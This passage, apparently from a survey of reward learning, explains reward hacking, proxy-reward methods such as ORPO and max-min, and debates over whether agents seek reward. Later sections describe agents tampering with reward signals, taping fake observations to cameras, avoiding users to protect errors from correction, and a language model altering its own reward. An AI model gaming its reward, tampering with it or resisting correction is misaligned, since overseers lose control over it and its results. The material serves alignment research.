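Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns a true reward of 20 − 1 = 19. The proxy differs from the true reward only in the intermediate state, where it is 1 instead of −1.

| Policy | Average proxy reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
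| Always move on | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 1 | −1 |

An agent that optimizes the proxy goes to the intermediate state and stays there, which gives the lowest possible true reward. Even a much smaller error, such as a proxy reward of 0.2 in the intermediate state (a hundredth of the reward at the goal), would have the same effect.

The failure requires a goal the agent can't reach often and a useful state it can occupy indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also consider proxies that mix reward with value, (1 − β) · reward + β · value. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck if β is more than about 0.06. They prove that for any fixed β above 0, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

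One explanation for such proxies is that people may compare two short pieces of behaviour partly by how promising the resulting situation is. The standard method for fitting a reward model would then treat that promise as reward. When people compare single steps from the same state, the method recovers the value function exactly, up to a constant.

Nobody makes such choices in this setting, but a model fitted to returns can confuse reward with value for a different reason. Suppose every logged episode either contains one full cycle, with a return of 19, or never leaves the common state, with a return of 0. These returns determine only the sum of the rewards for the intermediate state and the goal, as with the key and the lamp. An even split gives 9.5 to each, nearly fifty times the reward needed to trap the agent. The intermediate state leads to the goal in every successful episode, so nothing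 in the data contradicts this split.

Models that score progress have the same weakness if the agent receives the score as a reward, because it can collect the score at every step it spends near the goal. RUDDER and *AcceRL* avoid this by rewarding only changes in the score. Spreading a reward to steps before the event, which produced false positives in Crafter, is a mild form of the same problem. Using the best policy's advantage as the reward is safe in theory, but Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues (2024) in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated that advantage.

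The clearest real case Marklund and colleagues give comes from Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained Atari agents with reward models learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward model gave a positive reward at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues note that their theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example, and that real reward models are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

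### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the one that collected the data, rather than as any reversal. A proxy qualifies if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the state–action pairs that the base policy visits. This excludes rewards that nobody would use as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy's, so a mediocre policy that still improves on the base policy does not count.

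Optimizing a proxy can lower the true reward even when the two are highly correlated. In the three-state example, suppose the base policy waits in the intermediate state with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise moves on. The rare visits to the goal account for nearly all the variation in both rewards, so their correlation r is 0.994. Optimizing the proxy still lowers the true reward to −1.

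A model that fits every return may not predict per-step rewards that correlate positively with the true ones. In the earlier two-step example, the model predicted 5 and −4 for true rewards of 0 and 1, which is a correlation of −1.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), penalizes policies that visit different states and actions from the base policy. It maximizes

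J_proxy(π) − λ · √χ²,

where J is now an average reward per step and λ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, multiplied by √(1 − r²). To compute χ², divide the new policy's visit frequency for each state–action pair by the base policy's, average this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1. A weaker correlation therefore leads to a stronger penalty.

In the three-state example, an agent that stays in the intermediate state spends all its time on a state–action pair that makes up about 0.1 per cent of the base policy's steps. The penalty is about 6.3, far more than the proxy reward of 1. The best choice under this objective is to keep the base policy, which avoids the disaster but also misses the slightly better policy that never waits.

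Chatbot training usually penalizes changes in action probabilities rather than changes in visit frequencies. But a small change in one action can lead to very different states, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalizing changes in visit frequencies gave higher true returns in all their environments.

### Experiments with traffic, pandemics, insulin and tomatoes

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compared ORPO with a more pessimistic method. Four of their five environments have proxies that people designed by hand:

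| Environment | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: automated cars merge onto a highway | Short commutes, gentle acceleration, safe gaps | High speed replaces short commutes |
| Pandemic: an agent sets lockdown rules | Few infections, low political cost, mild and steady rules | Leaves out political cost |
| Glucose: an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient | Low health risk | Low expected cost to the patient |
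| Tomato: an agent waters plants on a grid | Number of watered tomatoes | Adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler |

These experiments therefore test what happens when an agent optimizes a wrong reward, not whether a model can learn a reward from sparse scores. Only the fifth environment has a learned proxy, where a language model optimizes the output of a 70-million-parameter reward model fitted to preference data, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the true reward.

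The new method, called max-min, considers every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy, and trains the policy to maximize the lowest return that any of them gives. If all rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the guaranteed gain over that policy is

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²),

where P is the new policy's average proxy reward.

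For example, suppose the base policy takes four actions equally often, and the proxy reward is +1 for two of them and −1 for the others. A policy that takes the two +1 actions equally often has P = 1 and χ² = 1, so the penalty is zero and the guaranteed gain is r. A policy that takes only one of the +1 actions also has P = 1, but its χ² is 3. Its guaranteed gain is 0.28 if r is 0.9, and −0.90 if r is 0.4. The penalty accounts for the possibility that the proxy overrates the chosen action.

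The table shows true returns, with proxy returns in brackets. "ORPO, retrained" uses a better-trained network to estimate the visit frequencies. The true returns for Glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | ORPO | ORPO, retrained | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 (1,474) | −666 (1,543) | −799 (1,501) | −750 (1,547) |
| Pandemic | −12.0 (−12.0) | −12.8 (−10.6) | −11.1 (−11.1) | −11.0 (−11.0) |
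| Glucose | −79.7 (−118) | −49.7 (−67.5) | −48.3 (−59.6) | −48.2 (−66.4) |
| Tomato | 6.0 (6.4) | 9.1 (9.1) | 8.0 (8.0) | 8.2 (8.2) |

Reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, occurred once, when ORPO raised the proxy return in Pandemic but lowered the true return below the base policy's. The retrained version avoided this, so poor estimates of the visit frequencies may have contributed. A version of max-min that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did best in Pandemic, with a true return of −9.9. The comparison includes no agent without a penalty, but Laidlaw and colleagues report that optimizing the proxy alone lowered the true return below the base policy's in every environment they tested, including traffic, pandemic and glucose control.

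Liu and colleagues emphasize worst-case returns, on which max-min leads everywhere except in Tomato. This lead is expected because max-min optimizes worst-case return. On true returns the two methods are close, and ORPO is ahead in Traffic and Tomato. The comparison favours ORPO in one respect, because its settings were those with the best true return, which a developer could not observe in practice.

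The choice of r matters more than the choice of method. Liu and colleagues trained max-min with nine values of r in each of the four environments, and it beat the base policy's true return in only 13 of the 36 settings. In Traffic, r = 0.4 gave −733 and r = 0.5 gave −1,034. ORPO beat the base policy in 15 of 36 matched settings, which covered only a narrow range of penalties. Neither method comes with a reliable way to choose r when the true reward is unavailable.

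### What the remedies assume and cost

A penalty for leaving the data relies on the base policy already being acceptable. In a task with sparse rewards, an unskilled agent may almost never succeed, and a policy that stays close to its behaviour will also fail. The penalty also depends on r. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of state–action pairs with known true rewards, but an agent that receives one score per episode has no such sample. Even a well-chosen penalty rules out good policies along with bad ones if both are far from the data.

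Discounting uncertain rewards lets the agent move further from the data where its predictions seem reliable. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when several Q-networks disagree about an action or when human ratings of it vary. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents than baseline methods on grid and robot-control tasks, using simulated raters instead of people.

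The method assumes that larger errors come with greater uncertainty. Like the watering robot's cautious method, it fails when all the models make the same mistake, such as splitting credit evenly between the intermediate state and the goal. Ratings from several people would also be unavailable if the environment supplies a single score. In Liu and colleagues' language-model experiment, averaging five reward models trained from different random seeds gave the highest proxy return (−0.17) but the lowest true return of the trained policies (16.12, against 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for ORPO). This result applies only to averaging, because training did not penalize the policy for disagreement among the models.

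Discounting an uncertain reward by multiplying it can make a possibly harmful action look safer. Multiplying by 0.2 turns a reward of +10 into +2, but it also turns a penalty of −10 into −2. Subtracting an amount for uncertainty prevents this, but it makes the agent avoid unfamiliar actions that are in fact good. Either way, the agent has to train several models instead of one.

Refitting on fresh experience can correct a shared mistake, as it did for the key and the lamp. If an agent with the even split waits in the intermediate state for ten steps before the episode ends, its return is −10 instead of the predicted 95. That return, together with the earlier scores, determines both rewards. The correction requires one bad episode, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be with a patient or a vehicle. It also requires that the true reward is still available, that the model receives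 the information that determines it, and that the mistake changes the score, which it did not in the two-step task with returns of 0.40 and 0.39.

Human feedback can replace the missing scores, but giving it takes people's time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for a repaired proxy has a true return at least as high as the reference policy's. This rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but the policy may still be far from optimal under the true reward.

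## Arguments about what such an agent comes to pursue

The results on reward hacking compare returns, so they apply regardless of how the agent works internally. A separate debate is about what the agent aims for. An agent that plans with a learned estimate of reward might pursue the true reward, the estimate, or something else that happened to be correlated with reward in training. The answer matters most for agents that can think of plans nobody anticipated, such as taking over the device that sends the reward.

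### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical AI systems that learn the way the human brain does, argues that a capable planner will pursue whatever its own learned evaluator rates highly. The argument appears in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) and again in *Reward Function Design*. It has six steps:

1. A planning agent has to judge a plan before carrying it out, but the true reward arrives only afterwards.
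2. The agent therefore judges plans with an evaluator that it has learned from past rewards.
3. Training pulls the evaluator towards the true reward, but only in situations the agent has met.
4. Inventive plans lead to situations it has not met, where the evaluator and the true reward can differ.
5. The agent picks the plan its evaluator rates highest, even if the true reward for that plan would be low.
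6. The true reward corrects the evaluator after the plan has run. For some plans, such as escaping from the developers' control or editing the reward function, that is too late.

Byrnes thinks the clearest examples are human. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but their learned evaluation of the plan is negative, and that evaluation determines their choice. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which in effect changes the reward to match their evaluation. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but the same behaviour in an agent would be a problem for a developer who relies on the reward to control it.

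In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses "learned value function", "learned reward model" and "learned critic" interchangeably for the same evaluator, because only the ranking of whole plans matters there. In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes separates the reward model from the value function in the usual way and explains why an agent benefits from both. If the value drops during a simulated plan, the agent needs the reward model to tell whether it has just collected a reward or its value estimates are inconsistent. In the corridor task, the value falls from 1 to 0 at the correct turn, which is correct only because the turn earns a reward of 1.

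A planner such as TD-MPC scores a plan using both a reward model and a value function, and "evaluator" here means the whole calculation. Either part can mislead the agent. The reward model may give the lamp credit that belongs to the key, or the value function's estimates may be accurate only if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the past.

### The objection that value should differ from reward

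Byrnes originally wrote that the value function will differ from the reward function. A critic objected that it is supposed to. If the reward is for being high up, an agent at the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because it will soon be at the bottom. A value function is correct if it solves the planning problem that the reward poses, which means satisfying the Bellman equation:

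v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · average of v(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. A difference between value and reward is therefore no sign of a fault.

Byrnes accepted this and agreed to compare the value function with the expected sum of rewards instead. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of Byrnes's introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, therefore calls for a value function whose estimate for a plan matches the plan's eventual reward. The argument holds despite this correction, because a learned solution to the Bellman equation can still be wrong about unfamiliar plans.

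The critic also pointed out that an evaluator can be accurate on average and still lead the agent to choose a bad plan. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans whose true returns lie between 0 and 1. Its evaluator is exact for 999 of them but predicts 5 for the other, which would earn 0. The average error is only 0.005, but the agent picks that plan because its predicted return is the highest.

### The dispute over whether agents pursue reward

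Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. The argument starts from what a training update does. In the simplest policy-gradient method, an episode with return R changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

R · [ sum over the steps of ∇ ln π(action | history) ],

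which makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. Nothing in this formula requires the policy to represent reward. If a robot earns reward for picking up litter, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to recognize litter and pick it up. The essay's analysis covers only methods of this kind, such as PPO, which do not build an explicit world model.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the claim, includes a counterexample that uses the same methods. A network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. If the network has no inputs, it learns to choose left, and it keeps doing so after training has stopped and the levers have swapped. If the same algorithm trains a recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input, and the levers occasionally swap during training, the network learns a policy that tracks reward.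 After training, it still switches levers after a few failures, although its parameters no longer change.

The recurrent network's use of reward does not show that it values the number itself. A network would act the same way if it aimed for the rewarding lever and treated each reward as evidence of which lever that was. De Font Reaulx (2026) formalizes this alternative with a hidden parameter that determines what is valuable, and treats reward signals as observations that help the agent infer it. To separate the two aims, an experimenter would have to let the agent raise the number without choosing the rewarding lever.

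Explicit search is a simpler case. Another contributor to the discussion gives the example of a system that generates n answers and returns the one with the highest reward-model score, which clearly optimizes that score. Turner agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from searching directly for high reward. The contributor also counts AlphaZero, a board-game program that combines search with learned value estimates, as optimizing reward, but Turner does not. Byrnes argues that when a planner searches with a learned evaluator, its immediate target is the evaluator's output.

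The outcome also depends on exploration. Policy-gradient training strengthens actions the agent has tried, so it doesn't directly reinforce tampering in an agent that never tampers with its reward. Critics reply that training can strengthen reasoning about reward even without tampering. Real rewards usually deviate slightly from the intended task, so a policy that works out what will be rewarded can do a little better in ordinary episodes. On the other hand, an agent that already cares about the task may deliberately avoid situations where the reward departs from the task, as people avoid addictive drugs. This would preserve its current aims, whether or not the developers wanted them.

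Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, in which the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. Byrnes expects the weak drive to be more likely, partly because learning depends on prediction errors. If the agent already predicts a reward accurately from the idea of eating candy, the error is zero. So when it later discovers that a signal inside it also predicts the reward, it does not learn to value that signal.

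Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, which is partly why Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that an agent might instead seek the return on its current action, or want developers to select it for deployment. An agent may also hardcode answers to faulty tests out of habit, without having any of these aims.

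### Controlling the signal and exploiting the model

So far, the reward the agent receives has also defined the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which defines the task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the observed reward, so that the observed reward no longer reflects the intended one.

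Suppose the plant-watering robot's owner gives rewards with a remote control. If the robot seizes the remote and presses the button itself, it is tampering. If it waters cacti because its reward model wrongly predicts a reward of 1, it is exploiting an error in that model, whether or not anything in the robot represents it as an error. The rewards help correct the model's error about cacti, because the robot receives −1 when the owner sees them wet, but they reinforce tampering, because the robot receives 1 when it presses the button.

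Byrnes describes a dilemma between over-sculpting and under-sculpting the evaluator. If training keeps adjusting the evaluator to match the observed reward, the agent learns to exploit flaws in that reward, including opportunities to tamper with it. If training stops early, the evaluator's errors remain.

### Which designs invite which failure

Everitt and colleagues ask when tampering would help an agent get more observed reward. Their example is a grid where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended reward is +1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock. Two switches on the floor set the weights in the implemented reward function. At first these weights wrongly favour rocks, but they change to the intended values if the agent visits the user.

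An agent that maximizes observed reward sets both weights to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks, it receives 3, while the intended reward is −1. The alternative is to score every simulated future with the reward function in force at the time of planning, k:

- standard agent: maximize the sum of R(s_t; Θ_t)
- current-reward agent: maximize the sum of R(s_t; Θ_k)

Changing the weights Θ later cannot directly improve the second sum, because Θ_k is already fixed. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) describe the standard agent as simulating evaluations and the alternative as evaluating simulations.

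| Design | Best behaviour in the grid | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes observed reward | Sets both weights to +1, collects everything | Tampering pays |
| Uses current reward function and foresees that new weights would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches, collects rocks | Protects its errors from correction |
| Uses current reward function and ignores that effect | Lets the user correct the weights, collects diamonds | Follows errors until someone corrects them |
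| Treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | Needs correct assumptions about how the evidence arises |

When the reward function is a model that keeps learning, an agent's incentives also depend on which version of the model it uses to score plans. Everitt and Hutter show that an agent can have an incentive to corrupt future training data if it scores plans with the model it expects to have after those data arrive. An agent that uses its present model has no such direct incentive. Dreamer roughly fits this second case, because it scores imagined episodes with its current reward head and does not simulate how the head will change. The main risk with its design is that the agent will exploit the head's errors.

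However, this protection is weak if the model learns from a single number. Suppose the robot bumps into the remote by accident and receives a reward of 1. Its model learns that pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot plans to press it again, even though it scores plans with its present model. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent cannot use scalar rewards to distinguish a good situation from one that merely corrupts the signal, because both explanations predict the same number. Their remedy is to use information about situations other than the current one, such as a person's comparison of two past events. An environment that returns only a score for the current episode does not provide such information.

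Under partial observability, an agent can also tamper with its observations. In another version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds the agent can see in the goal area, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Scoring plans with the current reward function does not prevent this, because that function gives the pictures a high score. Everitt and colleagues suggest applying the reward function to the agent's belief about the state instead. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures still believes that the goal area is empty. But if the reward function wrongly gives some beliefs a high score, the agent can still exploit it by reaching those beliefs.

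The formal results describe what would benefit an agent that optimizes a stated objective, but they do not settle Turner's question of whether training produces such an agent.

### Testing the premises

The experiments in earlier sections support some of Byrnes's premises better than others.

| Premise | Possible test | Evidence from those experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The agent relies on a learned evaluator | Alter the evaluator and see whether behaviour follows | Direct for Dreamer-type agents: a fixed memory in the reward head lowered returns in all twelve pairs of runs |
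| Training makes the evaluator accurate in familiar situations | Compare predicted and true rewards | Mixed: DreamerV3 missed many rare rewards in tasks it had practised |
| The evaluator errs in unfamiliar situations | Withhold rewards for some situations | Mixed: the watering robot misjudged cacti but not ordinary plants in the unmonitored half |
| Inventive plans lead to such situations | Track evaluator error as agents plan better | No direct evidence |
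| The agent follows its evaluator against the true reward | Make the two conflict | Direct for behaviour: the WebShop agent's success fell while its process reward rose |
| Correction can come too late | Offer an irreversible action in a sealed test environment | No direct evidence |

The premise about inventive plans is not obvious, because a plan can be new as a whole but consist of familiar steps. By the theorem of Jia and colleagues, a reward model fitted to episode scores can still predict such a plan's return well if the agent observes the full state. If the reward depends on the whole history, every new sequence can count as an unfamiliar state, and the model may no longer predict the return well. The argument is therefore stronger for partially observed environments.

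The first premise is also uncertain for language-model agents trained without an explicit planner. These agents may compare plans internally, but showing this would require finding the internal estimate they use to compare them, changing it, and observing a matching change in the agent's choices. None of the WebShop or ALFWorld experiments did this.

Turner proposes testing for reward-seeking by offering a trained agent a choice between completing its task and getting more reward without completing it. A reward-seeker would reliably choose the reward across many kinds of task, and would also try to influence the reward signal itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Anthropic researchers trained a language model on increasingly serious ways of gaming its tasks, then gave it the chance to alter its own reward. It did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as evidence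 against reward-seeking, but the evidence is limited because a model could seek reward without tampering, and the few cases of tampering don't show why the model did it.

The human examples do not settle the dispute either. People often sacrifice pleasure for other things, which fits Byrnes's argument. A contributor to the online discussion who has studied dopamine's role in decisions replied that people do optimize reward, but badly, and that better planners would do it more accurately. The contributor was not sure how to test this. Human brains also contain much besides reinforcement learning, so even a clear answer about people might not apply to artificial agents.
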